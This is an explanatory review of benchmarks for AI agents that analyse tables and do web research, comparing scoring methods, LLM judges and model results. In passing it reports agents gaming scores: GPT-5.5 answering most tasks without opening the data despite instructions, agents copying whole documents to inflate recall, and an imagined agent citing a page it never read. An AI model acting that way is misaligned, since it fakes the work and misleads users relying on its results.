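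Llama 3 70B assigned these scores, using a method called LLaMA-3-Eval. The team chose it over G-Eval, a similar method that relies on OpenAI's models, because it costs less and Llama's weights don't change. On the first ten tables, LLaMA-3-Eval scored AgentPoirot 0.03 to 0.05 higher than G-Eval did with each of four underlying models. Both methods ranked GPT-4o first and GPT-4 Turbo second. This supports using Llama in place of an OpenAI model, but it doesn't show that either method agrees with human judges.

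### DataSage and newer models

DataSage, an agent from ByteDance, uses more steps than AgentPoirot. According to Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DataSage*, it searches the web for background knowledge when it decides that the task needs it. Several simulated analysts then suggest questions, and the agent writes three versions of the code for each question it selects. The team compared it with other systems on InsightBench, with GPT-4o as the model in all of them:

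| System | Insight-level score | Summary-level score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without running code | 0.279 | 0.322 |
| Pandas Agent | 0.312 | 0.329 |
| AgentPoirot | 0.328 | 0.357 |
| DataSage | 0.353 | 0.406 |

GPT-4o scored 0.279 when given only the goal and a description of the table, with basic statistics and sample rows. AgentPoirot scored only 0.05 higher, which seems a small gain for the fifteen rounds of analysis in its original design. Either a model can guess many of the expected insights, or the judge gives too much credit for being on the right topic.

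Without its background knowledge step, DataSage's insight-level score fell to 0.332, and it lost most of its lead over AgentPoirot. The records are made up, so DataSage couldn't have found their trends on the web, and the background knowledge probably helped it choose better questions. DataSage scored higher on hard tables (0.341) than on medium ones (0.321), which suggests the difficulty levels don't reliably indicate how hard an insight is to find.

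AgentPoirot with GPT-4o scored 0.60 in the original tests but 0.33 here, which is more puzzling. Liu and colleagues used G-Eval, but switching judges changed the score by only 0.04 in the earlier comparison. The version of GPT-4o, the judge's instructions or the way the team ran the agent may also have differed. InsightBench scores from different papers therefore shouldn't go into one ranking.

Newer models have done little better in a similar test on real data. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) used six government datasets and took 56 findings from their official reports as the expected insights. With GPT-4o as the judge, AgentPoirot's insight-level score was 0.338 using Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.295 using GPT-5.1 and 0.292 using GPT-4o. All three models had to follow the same fixed procedure, which may have limited the newer ones, and six datasets are a small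 sample.

Hasegawa and colleagues examined 280 pairs of expected and predicted insights. The agents usually had the right topic but often missed the report's main argument. None of the predictions scored 3 or more out of 5 for mentioning the same figures as the expected insight. The team concludes that the agents can't calculate and present specific numbers accurately. That goes too far, because an agent could correctly calculate a figure that isn't in the report, such as one for a different year or group.

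### InsightEval's repairs to InsightBench

Some of the lost points may be InsightBench's fault. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *InsightEval*, examined 50 of its cases and found several kinds of error:

- Some goals were too vague to guide an analysis, and some cases lacked a goal or a table.
- Some questions concerned columns that didn't exist. One asked for a comparison of departments, but the table had no department column.
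- Some insights said there was too little data when the table contained what was needed.
- Some insights repeated others. Two in the same case both said that most hardware problems involved printers.
- Some insights had labels outside the four types, such as "time series".

A question about a missing column makes every agent look worse, while a repeated insight gives one finding double weight.

The replacement, InsightEval, also has 100 cases, but each has exactly ten expected insights. It adds two types, evaluative and exploratory. Experts curated the benchmark with a language model, which refined the goals, proposed new questions, wrote the code and drafted the insights for people to review. In a final check, human annotators judged 93.5 percent of the question sets correct and 92 percent of the insights sound. The model extracted many of the 1,000 insights from the tables, so InsightEval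 depends less on planted trends than InsightBench does.

InsightEval adds precision to the score. The judge scores each of the agent's insights against the closest expected one, and precision is the average of these scores. In the grocery example, the suburban finding scores 0.9 and the refund finding 0.1, so precision is 0.50. Combined with the recall of 0.55, this gives an F1 of 0.52. If the agent had left out the refund finding, precision would be 0.90 and F1 would be 0.68. Adding precision therefore penalises true insights that aren't among the expected ones, as well as false insights.

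A separate *novelty score* tries to correct this. It counts an insight as correct if it matches an expected one closely enough. Three language models then vote on each of the others, and any that gets at least two votes also counts:

novelty score = (matched insights + accepted new insights) / all the agent's insights

If the models accept the refund finding, the grocery agent scores (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.00 instead of 0.50. The score's name is misleading, because an agent that reported only expected insights would also score 1.00. The score is closer to a corrected precision than to a measure of originality.

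The voting models are given the goal, a description of the table's columns and the earlier insights. Zhu and colleagues don't describe the models recalculating the finding from the table's rows. If the models don't do this, they could vote for a false claim about refunds as easily as a true one, since both are plausible.

These are some of the main results, with scores averaged over two LLM judges:

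| Agent | Insight recall | Insight precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoirot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.552 | 0.626 | 0.587 |
| AgentPoirot with GPT-4o | 0.529 | 0.549 | 0.539 |
| AgentPoirot with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.498 | 0.545 | 0.521 |
| DeepResearchAgent with GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.520 | 0.511 |
| Pandas Agent with GPT-4o | 0.497 | 0.513 | 0.505 |

GPT-4o without an agent had an F1 of 0.345. AgentPoirot with Claude also had the highest novelty score, 76.2 percent. Every agent had higher precision than recall, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to agents making safe, repetitive statements. Ten versions of the same correct insight can all match one expected insight, so an agent can repeat itself and still score well on precision.

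The team also had ten experts rate a sample of 30 cases, and F1 was closer to their ratings than recall was. This is limited evidence for F1, because F1 was higher than recall for every agent and would also be closer if the experts tended to give higher scores in general.

### Planted patterns with exact answers

Another way to avoid disputes over matching is to ask a specific question about a planted pattern. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,000-row samples of six public tables on subjects such as house prices and bicycle hire. One program changes part of the table, a second checks that the new pattern is clear, and a third calculates the answer. A model can't answer by recalling the original table, and the makers can easily produce new versions.

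In one type of question, the program makes an outcome rise and then fall as some other column increases. The agent has to name the column and give the value at the peak, to within 5 percent. Other questions ask about errors in the data, such as which label stands for a missing value. These are the September 2026 scores for agents that could run Python code:

| Model | Overall | Influences on the outcome | Data errors |
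|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.0% | 71.9% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.0% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.1% | 45.3% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.7% | 34.4% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.3% | 29.7% | 84.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.7% | 18.8% | 77.6% |

Most models struggled to find what influenced an outcome, even when the question described the shape of the relationship in statistical terms. Average accuracy on these questions fell from 51.0 percent with statistical wording to 32.8 percent with business wording.

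Jia and colleagues then gave the agents precalculated statistics, including estimates of how each column affected the outcome. Accuracy on influences rose from 41.9 to 68.0 percent, with the largest gain on business questions. The models seem able to interpret many of these patterns but often fail to choose the analysis that would reveal them. This is a serious weakness for the grocery manager, who is unlikely to ask for "an inverted-U relationship."

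### DABStep, KramaBench and DiscoveryBench

Three other benchmarks also give the agent a question, but use existing data without planted patterns:

| Benchmark | Data | Tasks | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DABStep | Card payments, fee rules and a manual | 450 | A specific value or list |
| KramaBench | About 1,700 files from 24 sources in six fields | 104 | A result calculated from the right files |
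| DiscoveryBench | Data from published studies | 239 in the real-data test set | A hypothesis that matches the study's |

DABStep comes from Hugging Face and the payments company Adyen. The agent gets 138,236 transactions, but *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) attributes the main difficulty to the written rules. An agent that reads only the column names can write good code and still calculate the wrong fee. The best agent in the original tests answered 76.39 percent of the easy tasks and 14.55 percent of the hard ones correctly.

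In September 2026, *Data Agents* (2026) reported that its own system, DataAgent, solved 94.44 percent of DABStep's 72 easy tasks and 50.79 percent of its 378 hard ones. That is 260 correct answers out of 450. DataAgent scored highest among the systems compared, but the comparison may not have included the best available. In March, NVIDIA's *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist* (2026) had reported first place for an agent that builds reusable tools. Adyen and Hugging Face have since stopped validating new entries to their *DABStep Leaderboard* and announced a second version.

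The software around the model makes a large difference on DABStep. Adyen's entry with GPT-5.4 solved 22.2 percent of the hard tasks, while another system solved 45.24 percent with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the tasks are versions of the same question with a different merchant, month or other detail, so the benchmark is less varied than its number of tasks suggests.

On KramaBench, the agent has to find the right files, clean them and combine them before it can calculate anything. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports that the best version of the benchmark makers' own agent scored 22.1 percent. By October 2026, *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had reported scores of 82 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 81 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 79 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. With 104 tasks, the standard error is about 4 points, so these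 three are effectively tied.

GPT-5.5 scored only 22 percent in the same software, while the much older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 50 percent. Across the study's five benchmarks, GPT-5.5 answered 54 percent of the tasks without opening any data, despite instructions to calculate the answers. Its low KramaBench score is probably due more to skipping the data than to an inability to analyse tables.

DiscoveryBench is less exact than the other two. *Agentics 2.0* (2026) explains that a hypothesis has a context, variables and a relationship between them. In "At suburban stores, the cost of an order rises with distance", the context is suburban stores and the variables are cost and distance. An LLM judge splits the agent's hypothesis and the study's into parts, compares them on all three points and gives a score from 0 to 100.

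Scores remain low. In November 2026, Zhang, Tsang and colleagues (*OGDA*, 2026) tested three smaller current models with software that first builds a guide to the available data. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored highest, at 17.23. That system scored 79.45 for choosing the right variables but only 33.77 for identifying the context, meaning where or when the relationship applied.

Older models score higher in other tests, though not under the same conditions. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) reports a score of 26.9 for GPT-5 Mini, with the same model acting as judge. *Agentics 2.0* cites a best score of 33.7 from an earlier collection of tests. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) points out that DiscoveryBench scores like these measure agreement with the published hypothesis, not whether the agent carried out its analysis correctly.

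### Certainty, openness and unexpected findings

Exact answers remove most of the uncertainty in scoring. If the correct fee is €41.20, two teams with different LLM judges should get the same result, whereas AgentPoirot's score dropped from 0.60 to 0.33 when the judge changed. Exact answers can leak, though. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* recovered the answers to 59 of DABStep's hard questions from public sources.

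The drawback of supplying the questions is that someone else has already decided what to look for. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (2026) warns that a useful benchmark can still leave the central process of exploration poorly specified. An agent could answer every question about suburban delivery costs correctly and never think to check refunds. A high score on KramaBench is therefore consistent with a low score on InsightBench.

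InsightBench tests which questions an agent chooses to ask, but its scoring can't credit a good question that the benchmark's makers didn't anticipate. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) identifies the same gap in benchmarks of scientific discovery, which compare hypotheses with a fixed set of targets and don't directly assess well-supported hypotheses outside that set.

Giving no credit for unplanted patterns is more reasonable in made-up data than in real data. The rise in city refunds came from random draws, so a manager who acted on it would be responding to chance. In the chain's real records, the same pattern might reveal that a warehouse was sending out spoiled food. With made-up data, researchers could distinguish chance patterns from planted ones by generating a second table from the same rules. The rise in refunds would probably disappear while the suburban trend remained. With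 real data, they could check a new finding against later records. Either test would provide better evidence than a vote by language models that haven't analysed the rows.

### What a supplied table removes from the problem

Most of these benchmarks also leave out much of the work that comes before analysis, such as finding the data. KramaBench includes some of this work, but finding files may not be the hardest part. *SANA* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano on 83 KramaBench tasks. With the study's best planning and analysis tools, the model got 87.9 percent right when it had to search for the files and 91.6 percent when the software had already loaded them, a difference of three tasks. Replacing the best analysis tools with standard ones lowered the score to 63.9 percent.

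Agents can find the right file and still use the wrong rows. Sourati and colleagues found that selecting the wrong part of the data was the most common cause of errors after agents had opened the files. For example, government tables often list men, women and a total in separate rows, and Hasegawa and colleagues found that models sometimes added all three, counting everyone twice.

When a benchmark supplies the table, the agent also doesn't have to judge its source. It can accept the grocery chain's order records as given, but a table from the web might come from a company selling delivery software, or define costs differently. Collections such as KramaBench contain messy files, but someone has already chosen them for the task.

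Finally, some benchmarks don't require the agent to connect the numbers with written information. DABStep requires this for fee rules, but InsightBench doesn't. Liu and colleagues describe how AgentPoirot dismissed a sharp fall in sales in northern China in early February as random variation. The fall coincided with the Spring Festival, which the sales table didn't mention. Similarly, the grocery manager's order table can show that suburban deliveries became more expensive, but the reason may be in a letter from the contractor. Unlike InsightBench, ServiceNow's DRBench plants its insights in company files, and other benchmarks have agents build the table from web pages.

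## Tasks that combine web research with tables or private files

Researchers at ServiceNow built DRBench to test whether agents can combine a company's private files with public web sources. They argue that the three earlier families of benchmark (factuality, web-only synthesis and table analysis) don't assess whether an agent finds the most important insights, stays faithful to its evidence and adapts to a company's situation.

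The team's criticism of earlier benchmarks is partly fair. It cites FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench as an example of web-only synthesis, but that benchmark scores answers more than synthesis, and the team's own comparison table lists its method as "answer accuracy". The team cites DeepResearchGym as a factuality benchmark, but the same table lists it under "document retrieval". Earlier benchmarks had also addressed some of the team's concerns. DeepResearchGym checked citations, and InsightBench scored whether an agent found the main insights in a table.

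The team has stronger evidence for its claim about private data. None of the 11 earlier benchmarks in its table requires an agent to use both public sources and a company's own files.

### How DRBench builds a task

DRBench has 100 tasks, with 1,093 expected insights in total. The tasks concern three invented companies: a supermarket chain called Lee's Market, an online healthcare provider and an electric car maker. One task is to work out how Lee's Market can use FSMA 204, a US food-tracing rule, to improve food safety and customer trust.

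The team builds each task in five stages, with language models doing most of the writing and three annotators checking it:

1. *Company and user.* A model writes a profile of the company and of the employee who asks the question.
2. *Public source.* Annotators choose one dated article or industry report, and a model extracts insights from it.
3. *Question.* A model proposes several questions, and annotators choose and refine one that the article answers only in part.
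4. *Company insights and distractors.* A model invents facts about the company that help to answer the question, along with plausible facts that don't.
5. *Files.* A model outlines a document, spreadsheet, slide deck, email or chat, inserts one of these facts and fills the rest with irrelevant text.

The food-tracing task has six expected insights. Three, including the views of two regional grocers on the rule, come from a trade press article. The other three are in the company's files, and one of them is that Lee's Market reduced food waste by 8 percent in a quarter and saved $1.2 million. The files also contain seven distractors.

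The agent has to find all this in working copies of file-sharing, chat and email software. It also has access to the web.

### Four scores and a cutoff

The agent submits a list of insights with citations, and GPT-4o scores it in four ways:

- *Insight recall* is the share of expected insights in the list. The judge requires every important detail. Llama 3.1 405B reported that 85 percent of Lee's Market's transactions were linked to loyalty accounts, but got no credit because it left out the date.
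- *Distractor avoidance* is 1 minus the share of distractors in the list.
- *Factuality* is the share of the agent's insights that their cited sources support. Despite its name, it measures citation support, and an insight without a citation fails.
- *Report quality* is the average of six ratings from 1 to 10, for qualities such as depth, coherence and completeness.

The judge reads the list of insights from the top and stops at five more than the expected number. In early tests without this cutoff, several agents reached almost 100 percent recall by copying out whole documents. The five extra places allow for some reasonable findings that the team didn't expect.

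The cutoff is much stricter on large tasks. An agent can submit 11 insights on a task with 6 expected insights, but only 24 on a task with 19. If the agent starts the longer list with ten sensible points that aren't among the expected 19, at least five expected insights will fall outside the cutoff. The ServiceNow team acknowledges that this limits how well DRBench can reward new discoveries.

The team uses distractor avoidance to measure precision, but planted distractors are the only useless statements that lower the score. An agent that reports one of seven distractors scores 6 / 7 = 0.86, whether it lists two insights or twenty. *Dr-CiK* (2026), a benchmark that combines research with forecasting, instead calculates the share of cited documents that aren't distractors. If every insight cited a different document, the list of two would score 0.50 and the list of twenty 0.95.

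*Dr-CiK* also scores finding the right document separately from recovering the evidence in it. DRBench's recall doesn't make this distinction, so a low score could mean either that the agent never opened the file or that it missed the important line.

### Polished reports with missing facts

The team tested its own agent with several models, all from 2025 or earlier. These are some of the results without a separate planning step:

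| Model | Insight recall | Factuality | Distractor avoidance | Report quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.52 | 72.11 | 93.22 | 93.41 | 63.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.6 | 68.4 | 94.9 | 84.1 | 49.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.1 | 69.3 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 40.68 |
| GPT-4o | 16.23 | 61.44 | 95.86 | 89.94 | 40.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.86 | 42.24 | 95.79 | 81.08 | 30.59 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lowest score than an ordinary average does. For GPT-5, it is

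4 / (1/36.52 + 1/72.11 + 1/93.22 + 1/93.41) = 63.81

The ordinary average would be 73.8. Ten more points of recall would raise GPT-5's overall score to 70.4, while perfect report quality would raise it only to 64.5.

The most important result is the gap between report quality, which was above 90, and insight recall, which was below 40. The gap was even wider for GPT-4o, whose reports scored 90 for quality but contained 16 percent of the expected insights. Completeness is one of the judge's six quality ratings, but the judge sees only the report, the question and a description of the user. Without the company's files or the expected insights, it can hardly tell what is missing. The grocery manager would have the same problem, so a clear, well-organised report is weak evidence that the agent found the important facts in the chain's files.

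Distractor avoidance doesn't separate the models much either. An agent that reported nothing would score 100. The distractors also seem too easy, because the instructions for generating them call for facts from unrelated parts of the business, such as staffing figures for a question about pricing.

### Supplied files, office software and the web

The team also gave agents the files directly to test how much the office software hindered them. Recall of the expected insights rose from 36.5 to 38.9 percent with GPT-5 and from 22.6 to 31.0 percent with DeepSeek-V3.1, so navigating the software was a much bigger obstacle for the weaker model. OpenAI's deep research product did best with supplied files, at 42.0 percent, followed by Gemini at 40.9 and Perplexity at 34.2.

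An agent that had to click through the software in a browser found only 1.1 percent. It often repeated clicks that had no effect.

Much of the low recall comes from the models' failure to find public facts on the web. None of the nine models in this comparison found any of the expected public facts. With a detailed research plan, GPT-5 found 59.7 percent of the facts in company files, but missing all the public ones lowered its overall recall to 37 percent.

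The team blames poor searches. For the food-tracing task, agents searched for phrases such as "food safety best practices" instead of FSMA 204, the rule named in the question.

The scoring probably contributes too, because the expected public facts for each task all come from one article. In a task about personalised marketing, GPT-5 reported that data-driven loyalty campaigns had raised grocers' sales by 3.8 percent on average. The expected fact was an estimate from the consultancy BCG that retailers who excel at personalised marketing grow about 10 percentage points faster than their peers. GPT-5's finding was relevant but scored 0. Agents that scored 0 missed the facts in the chosen articles, but they may still have found useful information on the web.

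The comparison by source may also cover only a few dozen facts, rather than the hundreds in the full benchmark, since eight of the nine models' scores for company facts are multiples of 1/72.

### How reliable the recall score is

Four people checked 264 of the agents' insights to see whether each matched an expected one, and they agreed with the LLM judge 91.3 percent of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.683). These two figures imply that chance would produce about 73 percent agreement, because most of the insights didn't match an expected one.

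If the judge and the people accepted insights at similar rates, only about 43 of the 264 were matches, compared with 23 disagreements. The judge's scores are accurate enough to show that GPT-5 found more insights than GPT-4o, but not to reliably separate systems that differ by one or two points.

Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge changed recall by less than one point for each of five models and did not change their ranking. Report quality scores changed by about two points. Recall therefore depends little on the choice between these two judges, although both could be making the same mistakes.

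### Limits of invented companies

*DRBench* uses an invented company, so a model can't have learned its sales figures in training. It also plants facts, as InsightBench does, so that it can detect when a model leaves one out.

The planted facts are simple, though. The instructions ask for answers of 5 to 12 words that include a number, and each one goes into a single file, so finding it is closer to search than to analysis. The grocery manager might instead need to notice that the cost of suburban orders has risen for six months, which no file states directly.

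Real company files are also less consistent than DRBench's. Marketing and finance might report different costs per delivery because only one of them includes refunds. DRBench's annotators check sample files to make sure they don't contradict one another, so agents rarely have to resolve such conflicts.

Some planted facts are also less useful than others. Lee's Market's savings on food waste have little to do with customer trust, and a good consultant might leave them out, but they count as much as the share of suppliers that comply with the tracing rule.

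The 100 tasks are all based on the same three companies, which limits their variety. The published list includes one question about Lee's Market twice.

DRBench scores public and company insights separately, so an agent could get full recall without explaining how the two relate. A missing connection might lower the quality ratings, but these are too lenient overall to test this well.

A research agent with access to private files could also leak private information through its web searches, a risk that none of the four scores covers. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines this risk. For example, a search for "alternatives to" a named contractor could reveal that the chain plans to stop using that contractor.

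### Questions that need both a database and the web

*Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) presents HybridDeepResearch, which tests the connection between sources more directly. It has 380 questions with known answers. The makers had an agent try each question with only the database and again with only web search, and discarded those it could solve either way. The remaining questions follow three patterns, shown here with grocery examples:

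| Pattern | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Database, then web | 203 | Find the contractor that handles the most orders, then check whether its drivers are on strike |
| Web, then database | 58 | Find out which contractor's drivers are on strike, then calculate how much the chain paid it last quarter |
| Both at once | 119 | List current contractors and companies with strikes, and return the one on both lists |

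Agents can make mistakes when they carry information from one source to the other. For example, an agent might identify the contractor in the database but then search for delivery strikes in general and report on a more prominent company. Or it might find the contractor's name in the news but fail to filter the payments by that name.

On 120 harder questions, GLM-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 each solved about 50 to 54 percent at least once in eight attempts. Their average success rate on a single attempt was below 30 percent, which matters more to a manager who plans to run the agent once.

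GLM-5.2 was also run on the full test with software that coordinates several agents. It solved 93 percent of the questions with independent searches, but only 62 percent of those where the database search depended on a web result, counting a question as solved if any attempt was correct. The results suggest that using two sources is much easier when neither search depends on the other. HybridDeepResearch requires short answers, so it doesn't test whether an agent can explain what the combined evidence means.

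### DeepWeb-Bench and derived quantities

DeepWeb-Bench requires more analysis but uses only public sources. Each of its 100 tasks is an eight-by-eight grid, for a total of 6,400 cells. The rows are usually companies in the same industry, and the columns are questions about them. Experts chose the questions so that most answers don't appear on any page and have to be worked out from several figures.

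Every task has the same mix of columns:

- one *retrieval* question, whose answer a primary document states directly;
- four *derivation* questions, which require a calculation from several figures;
- two *reasoning* questions, which ask for the result of a hypothetical change or a future trend;
- one *calibration* question, which tests how the agent handles conflicting or missing evidence.

Each reference answer has a record of its sources and calculations. The record groups sources into four levels: official filings and rules, formal research and statistics, reputable media and analysts, and informal or unverified material. It also shows whether the sources agree. Readers can use the record to check a disputed answer, which would be hard with only an answer key.

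A correct value with a sound derivation scores 1, a partly correct answer 0.5 and a marginally relevant attempt 0.25. For questions with no reliable public answer, saying "not available" with a reason scores 1, a wide range with a method scores 0.5, and a precise figure scores 0.

In one case, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0 for giving an exact figure from an anonymous blog, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1 for answering that the company didn't disclose the figure. Few other benchmarks reward an agent for reporting that it can't find an answer.

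The first results, from May 2026, cover nine models:

| Model | Overall | Retrieval | Derivation | Reasoning | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.37 | 37.84 | 32.55 | 32.38 | 34.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.84 | 36.52 | 30.97 | 31.59 | 31.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.68 | 32.89 | 27.73 | 27.94 | 29.77 |
| GLM 5.1 | 28.18 | 34.19 | 27.06 | 26.70 | 29.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.97 | 33.80 | 26.87 | 26.80 | 28.89 |
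| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.73 | 33.72 | 26.77 | 26.37 | 28.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 26.54 | 32.25 | 25.34 | 25.84 | 27.00 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 24.06 | 28.56 | 22.94 | 23.70 | 24.69 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16.79 | 26.21 | 15.36 | 15.13 | 16.39 |

An agent whose attempts were all marginally relevant could score 25 without getting a single cell right, so a score of 33 doesn't mean that a third of the answers were correct.

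The time limit may also have lowered the scores. Agents had 30 minutes per task, or about 28 seconds per cell, and any cell they left empty scored 0. An analyst would expect to need much longer to calculate 64 figures from company filings.

GPT-5.5 graded the answers and also came first, 1.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. Its grades agreed well with human grades on a sample of 200 cells (a kappa of 0.82), and grading against detailed reference answers leaves less room for favouritism than rating style would. But a lead this small could still come from a slight bias, or from running GPT-5.5 in different software.

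### Why agents failed

Two annotators examined 500 failed cells and gave each one a cause:

| Cause | Top four models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete calculation from the right figures | 31% | 24% |
| A precise answer where the evidence doesn't support one | 22% | 38% |
| An unexplained choice between sources | 18% | 14% |
| A drift away from the exact question | 15% | 12% |
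| Failure to find an available source | 14% | 12% |

A question about the Chinese carmaker BYD illustrates the most common failure among the top models. The agent had to calculate gross profit per vehicle from the revenue of BYD's car business (602 billion yuan), its gross margin (20.2 percent) and the number of vehicles delivered (4.27 million):

602 billion × 0.202 / 4.27 million ≈ 28,500 yuan

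GPT-5.5 found all three figures but applied the margin to the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan, which gives about 36,800 yuan. It received half credit. The paper reports this result as 34 percent below the reference, but by its own figures it is 29 percent above. The grocery manager could be misled in the same way if an agent applied the profit margin on groceries to delivery fees.

*DeepWeb-Bench* concludes from these causes that retrieval isn't the bottleneck, which seems too strong. The models averaged only 32.8 percent on retrieval questions, about seven points more than on derivation questions, even though the retrieval answers appear directly in primary documents. If agents could reliably find the right figures and read them correctly, they should have scored far higher. Most cells require calculation or reasoning, so it isn't surprising that most failures have causes other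 than retrieval.

Scores also varied widely by industry. The models averaged 83 percent on luxury goods companies but 15 percent on mortgage investment trusts, whose filings are less standardised. An overall score is therefore a poor predictor of how an agent would do in a particular industry.

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepWeb-Bench. It scored 31.11 with their WEB$HELL software and between 26.59 and 28.37 with three alternatives. The software changed the score by up to 4.5 points, almost as much as the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. Luna is one of the weaker GPT-5.6 models, so its score doesn't show how well the best current models would do.

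*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) also tests browsing and calculation. It generates questions from a database of linked facts and computes the answers with code. The best model answered 20 percent correctly, partly because some questions were faulty. People judged only 76 percent of the questions valid, and outdated facts accounted for about a third of the errors.

### Filling large tables from the web

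*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on tasks that are hard because of their size. It has 200 tasks based on real user queries, half in English and half in Chinese. Each task specifies the columns of a table, and the agent has to find and fill in every row. In one task, the agent has to list the date, tour name, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert over about 15 years, which comes to 533 rows. On average, people spent 2 hours 20 minutes and consulted 44 web pages per task.

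The scorer matches the agent's rows to the correct ones and calculates three scores. Suppose the grocery manager wants a table of the eight chains that closed their delivery services, with four columns. The agent finds all eight chains but gets the closing date wrong for four of them:

- *Success* is 0, because the table isn't perfect.
- *Row F1* is 0.50, because four of the eight rows are entirely correct.
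- *Item F1* is 0.875, because 28 of the 32 cells are correct.

These are some of the 2025 results, in percent:

| System | Success | Row F1 | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, several agents | 5.1 | 37.8 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial version with web browsing | 4.3 | 36.6 | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents | 3.6 | 38.5 | 62.2 |
| One person working alone | 20.0 | 69.2 | 82.4 |

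The success rate is extremely demanding because it counts only perfect tables, and the English tables contain 939 items on average. An agent that got each item right 99.9 percent of the time, with independent errors, would complete a table of that size perfectly only 39 percent of the time (0.999⁹³⁹). An agent with a low success rate can therefore still produce useful tables. The human success rate of 20 percent represents only four perfect tables, because ten people attempted two tasks each.

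Item F1 is more informative about partial success. Wong and colleagues found that recall was much lower than precision, so agents left out more than they got wrong. This is a serious problem for a manager, who can check the rows in a table but may not notice missing ones.

The automatic scores agreed with human scores about 98 percent of the time, a higher rate than for most report scores. Most of the cells contain names, dates or numbers, so scoring them requires little interpretation. The team had also revised any task on which agreement fell below 95 percent, so the rate would probably be lower on new tasks.

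Wong's team planned to include dedicated deep research products but dropped them because they often returned a long report with several tables when the task asked for only one table.

Newer agents do considerably better. Kim and colleagues report an item F1 of 78.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna with WEB$HELL, close to the 82.4 percent for one person. They don't report a success rate, so we can't tell how many tables were perfect.

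Tables that also require several steps of reasoning were much harder for the 2025 agents. In *DeepWideSearch* (2025), the agents succeeded on an average of 2.39 percent of tasks.

### Which gaps remain between the three families

Each of these benchmarks joins parts of the work that earlier ones tested separately:

| Benchmark | Private files or a database | Web | Calculation | Written report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
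| DRBench | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes |
| HybridDeepResearch | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepWeb-Bench | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| WideSearch | No | Yes | Little | No |

DRBench combines web research with private files, at least for finding facts. DeepWeb-Bench combines web research, numerical analysis and factual accuracy most fully, because its graders compare each figure with a documented answer rather than only checking the citation. WideSearch tests whether an agent can build the kind of table that InsightBench supplies, but not whether it can analyze one.

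Of the four benchmarks, only DRBench scores a report. It checks whether the report's sources support its claims, not whether the claims are true, so a report based on an outdated industry article could get full marks for factuality.

Benchmarks also don't fully test whether an agent can connect a pattern in private data to its explanation on the web. For example, a fuel surcharge announced on the contractor's website might explain the rise in the grocery chain's suburban delivery costs. HybridDeepResearch comes closest to testing this, but its questions specify what to look for. A fuller test would put the rise in the order table and the surcharge on a public page, and give credit only if the agent noticed the rise without a hint and connected the two.

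## What agent traces reveal that finished reports do not

Even that fuller test would score only what the agent wrote. If the agent didn't connect the rising costs with the surcharge, the score wouldn't show whether it had missed the rise, never found the contractor's page, or read the page and forgotten it. The agent's trace, which records its searches, page visits and intermediate steps, can often show which of these happened.

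### One false sentence, four possible runs

Suppose the grocery agent's run goes like this:

- *Step 3.* It searches for the rules on delivery drivers.
- *Step 4.* It opens a government page about the new law against using self-employed drivers.
- *Steps 5 to 30.* It compares van leases, contractors' fees and rivals' prices.
- *Step 31.* It searches for the hourly rates of self-employed drivers and bases its costs on them.
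- *Step 40.* It writes that the chain can use self-employed drivers.

A fact-checker could discover that the last statement is false, but not what went wrong. At least four different runs could produce the same sentence:

| What went wrong | What the trace contains | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never looked for the law | No search about drivers' status | Better planning |
| It searched badly | Vague queries and no useful results | Better queries |
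| The site blocked it | A failed attempt to open the page | Another way to read pages |
| It read the page and ignored it | The text of the law at step 4 | Better notes, or a check before writing |

A good report can also come from a bad process. An agent might correctly guess what a law says from its training and cite the government page without opening it. The statement would pass a fact-check and a citation check, but the same habit would produce an error as soon as the law changed. *TRACE* (2026) uses the term "high-score illusion" for scores that ignore the process.

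*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests how much a judge can learn from the final output alone by inserting faults into correct runs of a simulated customer support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of these runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the fault-free runs just as often because their replies were identical. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of these types and flagged none of 100 fault-free runs. However, a support desk with fixed rules is much easier to check than open research.

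### FutureSearch's checks on single steps

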